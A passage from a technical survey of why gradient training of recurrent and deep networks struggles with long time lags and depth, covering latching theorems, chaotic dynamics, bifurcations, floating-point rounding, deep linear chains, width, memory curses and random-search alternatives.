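The vanishing gradient probably does not explain all of these failures, because the unit's memory is also unreliable. At a self-weight of 1.25 the threshold is only 0.08, while noise with a variance of 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.45. A single noise value below −0.89, which occurs about once every 40 steps, is enough to flip a unit resting in its positive state. Several weaker values in a row can also flip it. Unless training also raises the self-weight, the unit will often lose its bit during a long sequence even if the first three inputs are right.

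### Four theorems about stored bits

The proof covers networks of any size. The state $s_t$ is now a list of numbers, and each step applies some smooth rule $M$ to it and adds the new input:

$$s_t = M(s_{t-1}) + u_t.$$

The slopes of $M$ form a matrix, $M'(s)$, which describes how a small change in one state alters the next. An attractor was one output value for Hochreiter's single unit, but here it is a state of the whole network or a set of such states. Its basin of attraction contains all the starting states that lead to it. A network with two attractors can store a bit by keeping its state in one basin or the other.

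Bengio and colleagues assumed that the attractors are hyperbolic, which they defined as having every eigenvalue of $M'$ below 1 in absolute value at every point of the attractor. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a change in a particular direction. Such an attractor lies within a region where $M$ keeps shrinking small changes, and they called a network robustly latched while its state stays in that region. The region can be smaller than the basin. For the single unit with $w = 2$, the basin of the positive state includes every output above 0, but small changes shrink only where the output is above 0.71.

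Theorem 1 shows that if $M'$ stretches changes in at least one direction at some state, then $M$ moves that state and some nearby state further apart. The proof chooses the nearby state along a direction that $M'$ stretches, close enough that the curvature of $M$ cannot cancel the stretching. The theorem covers only a single time step. But if the state remains in a region where $M'$ stretches changes and the stretching continues, a small uncertainty grows exponentially, and noise may carry the network into the wrong basin.

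Theorem 2, a standard result, covers the opposite case. If $M'$ shrinks changes in every direction throughout a convex region, then $M$ brings any two states in that region closer together.

In Theorem 3, Bengio and colleagues used this to show that limited noise cannot erase a latched bit. Suppose that within a distance $d$ of the network's noise-free path, $M$ shrinks differences by at least a factor $\lambda < 1$. If each noisy input is smaller than $(1-\lambda)d$, the state stays within $d$ of that path. A deviation of at most $d$ shrinks to at most $\lambda d$ in one step, and the new noise adds less than $(1-\lambda)d$, so the total stays below $d$. For the unit with $w = 2$, taking $d = 0.5$ gives $\lambda = 0.42$, so noise of up to 0.29 is harmless. This limit is safe but not exact, since the true threshold is 0.53.

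Theorem 4 is the one about gradients. The effect of the starting state on a later one is a product of the matrices along the way:

$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_0} = M'(s_{t-1})\,M'(s_{t-2})\cdots M'(s_0).$$

If the network is robustly latched from time 0, every factor shrinks changes, and the product tends to zero as $t$ grows. Theorem 3 depends on the same shrinking. The rule $M$ acts the same way on a small disturbance from noise and a small change that would have improved the answer, so a network that damps the noise also damps the useful change.

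A single run can pass through both regions. If the unit with $w = 2$ starts with a total input of 0.01 and no noise, its output climbs slowly at first. The effect of a small change in the starting value grows with it, reaching about 79 times the original change after seven steps. As the unit then settles into its positive state, the effect shrinks. It is smaller than the original change after 11 steps and less than a millionth of it after 19.

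The published proof of Theorem 4 has a gap for networks with more than one unit. The definition of a hyperbolic attractor refers to eigenvalues, but the proof treats the matrices themselves as smaller than 1. A matrix whose eigenvalues are all 0.5 can still enlarge some signals tenfold in one step, although multiplying by it repeatedly eventually shrinks them toward zero. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) closed the gap for the most important cases. It used the average rate of growth over many steps to prove that the influence of an early state vanishes exponentially whenever a recurrent network converges to a stable fixed point or a stable cycle.

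### What the weight gradient leaves out

Written out over all earlier times $\tau$, the gradient of a recurrent weight is

$$\frac{\partial E_t}{\partial W} = \sum_{\tau \le t} \frac{\partial E_t}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_\tau}\,\frac{\partial s_\tau}{\partial W}.$$

Theorem 4 shows that the middle factor approaches zero. El Hihi and Bengio's *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* describes the problem as "too many products" between distant states. In a latched unit with $w = 2$, if the weight has the same direct effect at each step, the last three steps account for 99.5% of the weight's total gradient.

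This affects more than the speed of learning. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the weights. A larger change might send an early state into a different basin and correct a wrong answer, but the gradient gives almost no indication of this because the error surface around the current weights is nearly flat.

Bengio and colleagues illustrated the consequence with two connected subsystems. Subsystem A detects an event at the start of a sequence, and subsystem B has to store the result until the end. Until B learns to store anything, A's early output hardly affects the final error, so A receives hardly any error signal. Once B stores bits reliably, its gradient vanishes by Theorem 4 and A still receives hardly any signal, so training B first doesn't solve the problem.

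Often only some of a network's units latch. Bengio and colleagues extended the theorems to this case by splitting the state into a latched part and the rest. Error signals may still travel through the rest, and training can make progress there. But the gradient barely reflects how changes in the latched part would affect later states, and those changes determine what the network stores.

### Memories without hyperbolic attractors

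The theorems hold for any measure of error, and Bengio and colleagues argued that they also cover some networks that do not settle into a single state. A network that cycles through a fixed set of states appears to be at rest if it is observed only once per cycle. A network that jumps rapidly from one stable state to another, like a simple digital machine, spends nearly all its time in regions where small changes to its state shrink.

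But a linear unit with a self-weight of exactly 1 can hold a value without a hyperbolic attractor, and its error signal neither shrinks nor grows. It also accumulates all the noise it receives. With a noise variance of 0.2 per step, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 after 100 steps and 45 after 10,000. The unit therefore fails the theorem's requirement to store information for an arbitrary length of time, but it can hold a bit over a known, limited period if the two stored values are far enough apart. The spacing has to grow only with the square root of the time lag. Hochreiter's proposed unit, which passes the error signal back at constant strength, takes advantage of the fact that a practical task needs less than the theorem requires.

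Keeping the self-weight at exactly 1 is also difficult. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) explains that small changes in a network's parameters almost always destroy this kind of memory, and proposes storing information in an oscillation instead. An oscillating network can return to the same cycle after a disturbance while preserving its phase, or position along the cycle. The gradient along the cycle neither vanishes nor explodes, and the oscillation survives small changes in the parameters. This does not refute the 1994 theorem, because nothing corrects the phase after noise shifts it. Mikhaeil and colleagues similarly found that in quasi-periodic networks, whose oscillations never repeat exactly, gradients may still grow or shrink, but more slowly than exponentially.

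A gradient that does not vanish over a long time lag can still be hard to use. Zucchet and Orvieto found in *Recurrent neural networks* that small changes in a network's parameters produce larger and larger changes in its output as its memory gets longer. For example, a linear unit that receives a steady input of 1 settles at $1/(1-w)$, where $w$ is its self-weight. Raising $w$ from 0.99 to 0.995, about half a percent, doubles the output from 100 to 200.

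### Chaotic networks

Bengio and colleagues left chaotic networks as an open question. In a chaotic network, the state stays within bounds but never settles into a repeating pattern, and two nearly equal states move apart exponentially. The researchers expected that either the gradients would vanish in these networks too or the networks would not resist noise.

Mikhaeil and colleagues settled what happens to the gradient. The standard measure of chaos is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow:

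$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\log\big\lVert M'(s_{T-1})\cdots M'(s_1)\big\rVert.$$

The largest Lyapunov exponent is calculated from the same product of Jacobian matrices that carries the error signal back through time. In a chaotic network this exponent is positive, so the product grows exponentially. In all the common kinds of recurrent network, including LSTM, the gradient provably explodes for almost every starting state that leads to a chaotic attractor.

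Chaotic networks do not avoid the conflict, because their gradients explode. Noise also quickly destroys any information held in the exact state. In principle, a network with two separate chaotic attractors could still store a bit reliably in which of the two it occupies, since weak noise would not erase it. But its gradients would still explode, and exploding gradients are no easier to train with than vanishing ones.

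Mikhaeil and colleagues trained three kinds of network to reproduce chaotic systems, including the Lorenz equations, a much simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. During training they reset the network's state to match the real data at regular intervals, which also cut off the error signal. For an LSTM on the Lorenz system, resetting every 30 steps worked well, while every 5 steps was too often and every 200 too seldom. The best interval was close to $\ln 2/\lambda_{\max}$, the time in which a small difference doubles. All three kinds of network did much worse when the researchers limited the size of the gradient instead.

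For temperature records from a weather station in Jena, the exponent is about 0.017, so the doubling time is about 41 steps. Greater numerical precision would help very little, because each extra binary digit halves the initial rounding error, but the error doubles again in about 41 steps.

### How a network acquires its stable states

The 1994 theorems describe a network that already has its attractors. A network that starts with small weights usually has only one, and training has to create the others. A change in the weights that makes an attractor appear, disappear or change its stability is called a bifurcation. For the single tanh unit without a bias, a bifurcation occurs when the self-weight passes 1.

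Kenji Doya suggested in 1993 that bifurcations could make gradients explode. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) uses his example of a single unit with a self-weight of 5 and an adjustable bias. If the unit is logistic, it has two attractors while the bias is between about −2.66 and −2.34. When the bias moves from −2.65 to −2.67, the upper attractor disappears, and the output of a unit resting there drops from 0.75 to 0.10. Because a tiny change in the bias causes a large change in the final output, the gradient near that point can be enormous.

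Pascanu and colleagues found that a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the gradient to explode. If the network is in the basin of an attractor that the bifurcation doesn't affect, little changes. The gradient explodes over long periods when a small change moves the state across the boundary between two basins, which can happen without a bifurcation. The appendix to the 1994 paper already described a version of this case, in which the state stays exactly on a boundary. Bengio and colleagues considered it improbable because the inputs would have to keep the state there at every step.

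Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues have since proved, in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, that in networks built from straight-line segments, one type of bifurcation drives the gradient to infinity and another drives it to zero. *Why Do Recurrent Neural Networks Suddenly Learn?* reports that on several short-term memory tasks, accuracy stayed flat during a long search phase and then rose suddenly, and that bifurcations marked the transition. A flat learning curve is therefore poor evidence that more training would be useless, but it also doesn't show how long any improvement would take.

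Pascanu and colleagues also criticised the 1994 analysis for treating input as bounded noise. In real tasks, the input is supposed to move the network from one attractor to another when something important happens. Bengio was an author of both papers, which gives the criticism some weight. The 1994 argument about rapid jumps answers part of the criticism, but a state that stays near a boundary for a while passes through a region where signals grow, as in the run that began at 0.01.

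### Evidence from trained networks, and the limits of the claim

The theorems apply only if trained networks store information in hyperbolic attractors. Johnston (2024), in *Learning Sequential Patterns with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained more than 40,000 recurrent networks of seven designs on 30 classification tasks, using more than 14 years of processor time. He concluded that the common rule that networks with vanishing or exploding gradients learn long-term dependencies poorly is incomplete. Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the problem of learning long term dependencies in recurrent neural networks*, reported that such networks can learn dynamics that do not correspond to hyperbolic attractors, and that the learning rate strongly affects whether they learn long-term dependencies.

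These results weaken the assumption more than they weaken the proof. By Theorem 4, a network that has learned to latch a bit should have a vanishing gradient, so finding one in a successful network at the end of training is consistent with the theorem. Networks that learn without hyperbolic attractors are a more serious problem, because the theorem does not apply to them. To classify sequences of limited length correctly, a network does not need to store anything forever or withstand every disturbance below a fixed size.

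Bengio and colleagues concluded that gradient descent becomes "increasingly inefficient" as the time lag grows, not that recurrent networks cannot learn long-term dependencies. They described ways to help it, such as using prior knowledge to choose the connections and starting weights, or training on short sequences first where the task allows it. On the latching task, training on short sequences quickly moved the weights into the right region, and the network could then go on to longer sequences. They also tested alternatives to ordinary backpropagation, some of which did not use gradients.

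The theorems do not specify how fast the gradient vanishes, and the rate varies widely. Over 100 steps, a latched tanh unit with a self-weight of 1.1 reduces the error signal to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of its original size. With a self-weight of 2, the fraction is about 10⁻⁷⁸.

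## How the cost of training grows with depth and time lag

More training steps can make up for a weak gradient if it still points the right way. The simplest assumption is that training time is inversely proportional to the gradient's size, because a weight in an early layer has to move a certain distance before the network solves its task. Under this assumption, the exponential decay described by Hochreiter, and by Bengio and colleagues, makes training time grow exponentially with depth or time lag.

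### What a million-fold speed-up buys

If each layer multiplies the error signal by a factor $q$ below 1, then $d$ extra layers multiply the number of steps by $(1/q)^d$. In the same time, a computer that is $S$ times faster can therefore train through

$$d = \frac{\ln S}{\ln(1/q)}$$

more layers. For a computer a million times faster, this gives:

| Factor per layer | Extra layers from a million-fold speed-up | Wait per extra layer if speed doubles every year |
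|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 3.6 | 5.5 years |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 131 | 8 weeks |
| 0.99 | 1,375 | 5 days |

The first row uses Hochreiter's estimate for a single path at his starting weights. The second row uses the best case for a logistic unit with a weight of 1. A given speed-up adds a fixed number of layers, so at a factor of 0.25, a second million-fold speed-up adds only another ten. The true figures are slightly lower because each step also takes longer in a deeper network.

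The factor by which each layer multiplies the error signal matters far more than the speed of the computer. Raising that factor from 0.25 to 0.9 makes the signal 3.6¹⁰, or about 370,000, times stronger after ten layers. If computer speed doubled every year, it would take more than 18 years to increase by as much.

In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber estimated that computers built on graphics processors had a million times the power of desktop machines of the early 1990s. He judged that this let errors travel "a few layers further down" in reasonable time but did not really overcome the problem of vanishing and exploding gradients. He also thought those few layers largely explained the success of networks in image recognition contests at the time, so even a small gain in depth can be useful.

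The table rests on a crude assumption. It overestimates the training needed if the gradient recovers during training, as it did in some of Hochreiter's networks once their self-connections had grown, and underestimates it if the weak gradient points in the wrong direction or the later layers settle on a solution that ignores the early ones. In a feedforward network, a larger learning rate for the early layers would compensate for the weak gradient, but that changes the update rule. A recurrent network can't have a separate learning rate for early time steps, because every time step uses the same weights.

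### When rounding discards the update

More training steps help only if each step changes the weight, and rounding can prevent that. When an update is less than half the gap between the weight and the next number the computer can store, the weight does not change.

*On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias* (Xia, Massei and colleagues, 2022) gives the largest relative rounding error for 32-bit numbers as 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the weight, the learning rate and the signal at the output are all close to 1, and each layer multiplies the signal by 0.25, the update after 12 layers is about 0.25¹², which equals 2⁻²⁴. Adding 2⁻²⁴ to a weight of 1 gives a result exactly halfway to the next larger 32-bit number, and it is rounded back to 1. (Numbers just below 1 are closer together, so a decrease survives for one more layer.) The next step starts from the same weight with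 the same gradient, so even a billion more steps would leave the weight unchanged.

| Format | Largest relative rounding error | Layers until the update disappears, at 0.25 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 2⁻⁸ | 4 | 53 |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 2⁻¹¹ | 6 | 73 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 2⁻²⁴ | 12 | 158 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 2⁻⁵³ | 27 | 349 |

Each extra bit of precision adds half a layer to the depth at which weight updates still register if the gradient shrinks by a factor of 0.25 per layer, and between six and seven layers if the factor is 0.9. The limit also depends on the learning rate and the size of the weight. At a factor of 0.25, a learning rate of 0.001 lowers it by five layers. A weight of 0.01 raises it by three or four, because floating-point numbers are closer together near zero.

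Xia and colleagues worked out when gradient descent gets stuck in this way. In one example they minimised $(x-1024)^2$ with 8-bit numbers. The format can represent 1024 exactly, but $x$ stopped changing from the eighth step on, before it reached 1024. One remedy, which they trace back to 1949, is stochastic rounding. It rounds up or down at random, with the odds chosen so that the result is right on average. An update of 2⁻³⁰ to a 32-bit weight of 1 then has a 1 in 128 chance of moving the weight to the next number the format can represent. Small updates therefore still take effect on average, but the number of training steps needed again grows exponentially with depth.

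Rounding still disrupts training in practice. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) studied networks that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Several widely used programs train such networks in bfloat16 without keeping a more precise copy of the weights, so any update smaller than 1/512 of a weight is lost. Singh checked every 100 steps and found that rounding had erased at least 79% of the updates to these weights. Keeping a 32-bit copy raised one network's success rate on simulated tasks from 89.0% to 97.7% at the usual learning rate, and from 5.1% to 80.9% at a rate ten times lower. The training error fell even without the copy, so the learning curve showed little sign of the problem.

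In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), the training program keeps 32-bit weights and rounds only the version it uses to generate answers. Small updates add up in the 32-bit weights, and a typical weight in the rounded version changes once every 50 to 200 steps.

Higher precision is therefore a brute-force method that sometimes works. It worked for Singh because the updates were only somewhat too small for the number format. When the signal shrinks fourfold per layer, going from 32 to 64 bits raises the depth limit by 15 layers but doesn't speed up learning in the layers in between.

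### When noise hides the signal

The calculation so far also assumes an exact gradient. In practice, the computer estimates it by averaging the gradients of a limited number of training examples, which vary at random. If this noise follows a bell curve, averaging $N$ sequences reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so detecting a signal ten times weaker takes a hundred times as many sequences.

Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned this into a price in data. If the signal shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ per time step, the number of sequences needed to detect it across a lag of $\ell$ steps grows as

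$$N(\ell) \propto \lambda^{-\kappa \ell},$$

where $\kappa$ is 2 for bell-curve noise and larger when extreme values are common. A million times more data then extends the lag by about 5 steps at a factor of 0.25 and by 66 at 0.9, half of what the same increase in steps bought. With noise heavy enough to make $\kappa$ equal to 3, the gain at 0.9 drops to 44.

If the signal instead decays more slowly than exponentially, for example in proportion to 1/lag, a million times more data makes the longest detectable lag a thousand times longer. Livi concluded that slowing the decay increases this lag more than adding data does, and that a more complex network can therefore need less data than a simple one. His theory concerns gated networks, whose units learn when to keep and when to overwrite information, and it assumes that the noise stays within fixed limits as the lag grows. It covers only whether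 the signal is detectable, and a network can still fail to learn from a detectable signal.

### Shamir's chain of single weights

None of these estimates account for how the weights change during training. The gradient could start tiny and then grow fast enough for training to succeed. Shamir (2018) proved that this does not happen in one simple case, in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*.

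His network is a chain of $k$ units, one per layer, without a response function. It multiplies its input by $w_1 w_2\cdots w_k$, which a single weight could do just as well. If the error is a function $f$ of that product, the gradient for weight $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_j} = f'\Big(\prod_i w_i\Big)\prod_{i\ne j} w_i .$$

With one weight the task is trivial. With many, each weight's gradient contains the product of all the others.

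Shamir first considered random starting weights with mean 0 and variance 1. The widely used Xavier rule, introduced by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio in 2010, prescribes the same mean and variance for layers of one unit. It keeps the average square of the signal the same from layer to layer, but the signal still usually shrinks. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8, so the product of 50 of them has an average size of about 10⁻⁵. A typical product is smaller still, around 10⁻¹⁴. The average square stays at 1 only because a few very rare draws give enormous products.

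He first proves that, except with exponentially small probability, gradient descent from such a start needs a number of steps exponential in $k$ to bring the error within a fixed distance of its minimum. The theorem holds for every learning rate up to $e^{ck}$, where $c$ is a small positive constant, so even an exponentially large learning rate does not necessarily help.

The proof compares how far the weights must travel with how fast they can move. For some constant $C$, the product of any $k-1$ starting weights is almost certainly below $e^{-2Ck}$, which makes every gradient about that small. Shamir then showed that the gradients stay that small throughout a region around the start with a radius of roughly $e^{-Ck}$. This was the hard part, because a gradient can in general change abruptly. Inside the region the output remains close to zero and the error remains high, so the weights have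 to leave it. With a learning rate of $e^{Ck/2}$, that takes at least about

$$\frac{e^{-Ck}}{e^{Ck/2}\cdot e^{-2Ck}} = e^{Ck/2}$$

steps, apart from a factor that grows only in proportion to $k$. The region is tiny, but the steps are far tinier.

Starting every weight close to 1 avoids a small product initially, but Shamir's second theorem shows that training still takes an exponential number of steps, provided the learning rate stays below a constant. Suppose the target for the product is −1. The weights are nearly equal, so they all fall together. By the time they reach 0.75, a chain of 50 has a product of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and progress almost stops. One weight has to cross zero before the product can turn negative. In a run with seven weights that Shamir plotted, one weight eventually crossed zero, then the others rose again and the network quickly reached the target.

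For a squared error with a negative target and a small enough learning rate, gradient descent does eventually solve the task. Shamir proved an upper bound on the number of steps that nearly matches the lower bound, with an exponent proportional to $k$ apart from logarithmic factors. Every few extra layers therefore multiply the training time, so a faster computer could solve the task in principle but would help very little in practice.

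Shamir then replaced each weight with a 25-by-25 matrix to test whether wider networks behave the same way. The product of the matrices had to equal minus the identity matrix, so the network had to learn to flip the sign of every input. He trained networks of 2 to 8 layers from three kinds of starting weights, with 50 runs for each, and stopped a run when the error fell below 0.1 or after one billion steps. The number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth, both with the Xavier rule and when every matrix started as the identity plus very small random numbers.

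The exponential growth disappeared when the random numbers added to the identity were larger. At eight layers, their standard deviation was about 0.07, compared with 0.005 in the version that failed. Both are ordinary choices, and using the larger numbers takes no extra computation.

Shamir cautioned that exponential times were "not particularly common" in experiments with other tasks. This may be because a single number can change from positive to negative only by passing through zero, where the gradients vanish, whereas a matrix can go around the flat region. His lower bounds might also not hold with random noise in the updates, adaptive learning rates or other starting weights. He regarded the theorems mainly as an obstacle to proving that gradient descent trains deep linear networks efficiently.

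### Width as a form of brute force

*Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) provided that proof within a year. It showed that gradient descent from Xavier initialization trains a deep linear network efficiently if the hidden layers are wide enough. The width must grow roughly in proportion to the depth, times factors that depend on the data. Training then takes about as many steps as it does for a single-layer network.

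Width helps because it evens out the luck of the draw. A random layer stretches some signals and shrinks others, and in a narrow layer the variation is large. The average length of a signal after 100 layers, starting from 1, can be calculated exactly for bell-curve weights under the Xavier rule:

| Units per layer | Average factor per layer | Average length after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
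| 10 | 0.975 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.9975 | 0.78 |

The loss per layer is roughly $1/(4m)$ for a width of $m$. If the width grows in proportion to the depth, the total loss stays about the same.

In the theory of linear networks, added computing power helps most when width grows in proportion to depth. A network with $L$ layers then has about $L^3$ weights, and the computation per step grows at the same rate. The number of steps does not rise with depth, so a million times more computing power is enough to train a network with a hundred times as many layers. The same increase would add only a fixed number of layers to Shamir's narrow chain.

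Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, proved that the width is necessary as well as sufficient for such random starts. If every layer is narrower than about $L^{1-\gamma}$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the error stays within about 20% of its starting value for a number of steps exponential in $L^\gamma$. If the width grows only as the square root of the depth, the error therefore stays in that range for a number of steps exponential in that square root. As in Shamir's theorem, exponentially large learning rates do not prevent this. The result holds with probability at least 90% once the network is deep enough.

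Hu and colleagues also proved that if the initial weight matrices are orthogonal, the width a network needs depends on the data but not on the number of layers. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a signal without changing its length, and so does a product of orthogonal matrices. The average factor per layer is then exactly 1. They showed that these products stay within 10% of this ideal throughout training, so the number of steps the network needs to learn does not depend on depth.

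Their experiments agreed with the theory. They trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700 on the same artificial data, using either random or orthogonal starting weights. With random starting weights, the width a network needed to learn within 10,000 steps rose in proportion to its depth, while with orthogonal ones it barely changed with depth.

An orthogonal start lets the width stay fixed, so the computation per step grows in proportion to $L$ instead of $L^3$. Apart from constants, this saves a factor of $L^2$, which is ten thousand at 100 layers. A researcher with a fast enough computer could therefore do without the orthogonal start. That was not so for the narrow chain, where each layer has one unit. An orthogonal start there means setting every weight to 1 or −1, and Shamir noted that gradient descent may then never reach the target.

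The exchange also depends on the Xavier rule, which researchers did not have in 1991. The rule makes the starting weights smaller as the layers get wider, so that the average square of the signal stays constant. Hochreiter's networks started with weights between −0.2 and 0.2 whatever their size. By his estimate, when the weight range is fixed, the factor per step rises with the square root of the number of units, so widening a linear network would eventually make the signal explode.

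### The first curse of memory

Widening a network helps less when the problem is time lag. In *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Li, E and colleagues (2020) analysed continuous-time linear recurrent networks trained to reproduce an output that depends on past inputs, each weighted according to how long ago it arrived. They found that both the number of units and the training time can rise exponentially with the length of the memory, and named this the "curse of memory" after the "curse of dimensionality".

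The number of units comes in because a linear network of $m$ units can only produce memories that are sums of $m$ exponentials, some of which may oscillate. These die away quickly, so a memory that fades slowly is hard to imitate. Li and colleagues considered one that fades as $s^{-(1+\omega)}$, where a smaller $\omega$ means a longer memory. To keep the error below $\epsilon$, the network can ignore everything older than about $\epsilon^{-1/\omega}$. Imitating the rest takes a number of units of the order of

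$$m \sim \omega\,\epsilon^{-1/\omega}.$$

For an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the formula gives 10 units when $\omega$ is 1, 50 when it is 0.5, 2,500 when it is 0.25 and a billion when it is 0.1. The formula is only an upper bound, since Li and colleagues proved that this many units are enough but left open whether far fewer would also be enough.

Their result on training time is a lower bound and therefore stronger evidence. They took a target with a short-term part, which the network can already reproduce, and a separate influence from about $1/\omega$ in the past, which it misses. The error is large, but the gradient multiplies the missing part by $e^{-w_k t}$, where $w_k$ is the rate at which unit $k$ forgets and $t$ is how long ago the input arrived. The error surface is therefore almost flat. Writing $\ell$ for the lag $1/\omega$, the time until the error changes noticeably is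 at least of the order of

$$\frac{e^{c_0 \ell}}{\ell^2\sqrt{m}},$$

where $c_0$ is a positive constant. If $c_0$ were 0.1, doubling the lag from 100 to 200 would lengthen this minimum about 5,500-fold. Using a hundred times as many units lowers the bound only tenfold, while each step takes at least a hundred times as much computation.

Their proof assumes that the input is pure noise, the units do not feed into each other, the weights change smoothly instead of in steps, and the network starts close to the short-term solution. Plateaus do not appear for every target, and in their experiments a network learned a simple fading memory without one. But a tanh network trained on data from a weather-like system went through similar plateaus, even with Adam, an update rule that adapts the learning rate of each weight. The plateaus ended after a long time, as in Shamir's chain.

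### The second curse of memory

In all the calculations above, training is difficult because a signal becomes too small. Another problem remains even when gradients neither vanish nor explode. As a network remembers for longer, it becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights, and Zucchet and Orvieto borrowed the phrase "curse of memory" for this effect. It happens because a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so with a longer memory, more steps contribute to the effect of a small change.

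For one linear unit with self-weight $\lambda$ and random, unrelated inputs of variance 1, they calculated the average square of this sensitivity:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}.$$

The typical sensitivity, its square root, is about 16 at a self-weight of 0.9, 500 at 0.99 and 16,000 at 0.999. Each increase in self-weight makes the memory ten times longer. The sensitivity grows even faster when successive inputs are similar, as they are in most real data.

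The curvature of the error surface near the solution rises with the square of the sensitivity, or about a thousandfold for each tenfold increase in memory. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable unless the learning rate falls by the same factor, but a rate that suits the sensitive weights is much too small for the others. If the number of steps rises in proportion to the curvature, the computation needed grows as the cube of the memory's length, so a computer a million times faster could handle a memory a hundred times longer. On this estimate, more computing power would help much more with the second curse than with the first.

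Changing the network's structure still takes less computation. Zucchet and Orvieto trained linear networks with 64 units to imitate networks with 10 units and a long memory. They trained each design for 10,000 steps, with its learning rate tuned separately. A fully connected network did worse as the memory grew. The linear recurrent unit, a design whose units are not connected to each other, did much better with about a tenth as many weights. Most of the improvement came from removing the connections between units. Without them, only a few weights are highly sensitive, and the Adam optimizer can give those a small learning rate while keeping a large one for the rest.

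They found that keeping the recurrent weight matrix orthogonal prevents vanishing and exploding gradients but can leave the network just as sensitive to changes in its weights. Adding hidden units can make the problem worse, because the effects of different weights overlap more and it becomes harder for the Adam optimizer to compensate. LSTM and related gated networks reduce the sensitivity somewhat, although their designers had a different purpose.

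### From linear models to networks with curved responses

Most of these proofs concern linear networks, which cannot compute exclusive-or. The known guarantees for nonlinear networks are far weaker. Du and Hu listed the widths that earlier papers had proved sufficient for training. For networks of rectified linear units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the sufficient width grew as the 30th power of the depth. For smooth response functions, it grew exponentially with depth, or polynomially if the network had skip connections, which carry signals past some of its layers. Real networks train at much smaller widths, so these figures mostly reflect the limits of the proofs.

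Widening the layers does not stop the error signal from shrinking in a network of logistic units. Under the Xavier rule, a wide layer of random weights leaves the average square of the signal about the same, but each unit then multiplies its share by a slope of at most 0.25. At the start of training, the signal therefore shrinks by at least about a factor of four per layer. The row for 0.25 in the first table is close to the best case for such a network. Larger starting weights could offset this shrinkage, but they also reduce many of the slopes. A tanh unit has a slope of up to 1, so a wide tanh network with small total inputs behaves much more like the linear networks in the proofs.

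That describes only the first step of training, and no theorem in these works gives the number of further steps a logistic network needs. The width results of Du and Hu and of Hu and colleagues also assume that each layer has its own random matrix, so they do not cover recurrent networks, which reuse one matrix at every time step. Li and colleagues' lower bound does cover recurrent networks, but only linear ones that have already learned the short-term part of their task. When Zucchet and Orvieto tested their theory on gated networks given ordinary text, it predicted the size of the signals well, but only at initialization.

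## Experiments that replaced gradient descent with search

Random search sends no error signal backward, so it avoids the exponential decay behind these estimates, though a longer time lag still makes each test of the weights take longer. In the early 1990s, researchers tried random search on the same small tasks that gradient descent was failing to learn.

### Six methods on three small tasks

After their proof, Bengio and colleagues compared six training methods, including ordinary backpropagation through time. Two of the others search at random. Simulated annealing changes one weight at a time by a random amount. It keeps every change that lowers the error and some that raise it, but fewer of these as a "temperature" setting falls. Accepting some worse changes lets the search escape a poor solution. Multi-grid random search draws points from a box around the best weights found so far.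 When it finds a better point, it moves the box there and shrinks it by a tenth. Because it accepts only improvements, it can handle flat stretches of the error surface but can get stuck in a local minimum.

Two more methods keep the gradient and change the size of the steps. The pseudo-Newton method divides each weight's gradient by the curvature of the error surface in that direction, so a weight on flat ground moves further. The time-weighted version, which Bengio and colleagues designed themselves, does this separately for each time step:

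$$\Delta w_i = -\sum_t \frac{\eta}{\left|\partial^2 E/\partial w_{it}^2\right| + \mu}\;\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{it}},$$

where $w_{it}$ is the copy of weight $i$ at time $t$. The small constant $\mu$ keeps the steps from becoming enormous where the surface is almost flat. It also limits the remedy, because once the curvature falls far below $\mu$, the divisor stops shrinking while the gradient continues to.

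The sixth method, discrete error propagation, replaces the S-shaped response function with a threshold that outputs 1 or −1. A threshold unit has no usable slope, so the backward pass carries desired changes instead: +2 to switch a unit on, −2 to switch it off, or 0. A random rule converts an ordinary error signal into +2 or −2, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the original signal. For example, a signal of 0.5 becomes +2 with a probability of 62.5% and −2 otherwise. A desired change of 2 remains 2 when it passes around a self-connection, so it doesn't vanish.

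The first of the three tasks was the latch described earlier, with three adjustable numbers: the self-weight and one starting input for each class. In the two-sequence task, the network also had to identify from the first three inputs which of two patterns began the sequence, then retain the answer through the noise that followed. Bengio and colleagues gave this network five units and 25 weights. In the parity task, a network with two units and seven weights had to report whether a sequence of 1s and −1s contained an odd number of 1s. Changing any single input reverses the answer.

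Bengio and Frasconi published figures for two of the tasks. These are for two-sequence inputs of 50 to 100 steps and parity inputs of 25 to 50 steps, where a presentation means one sequence shown to the network once:

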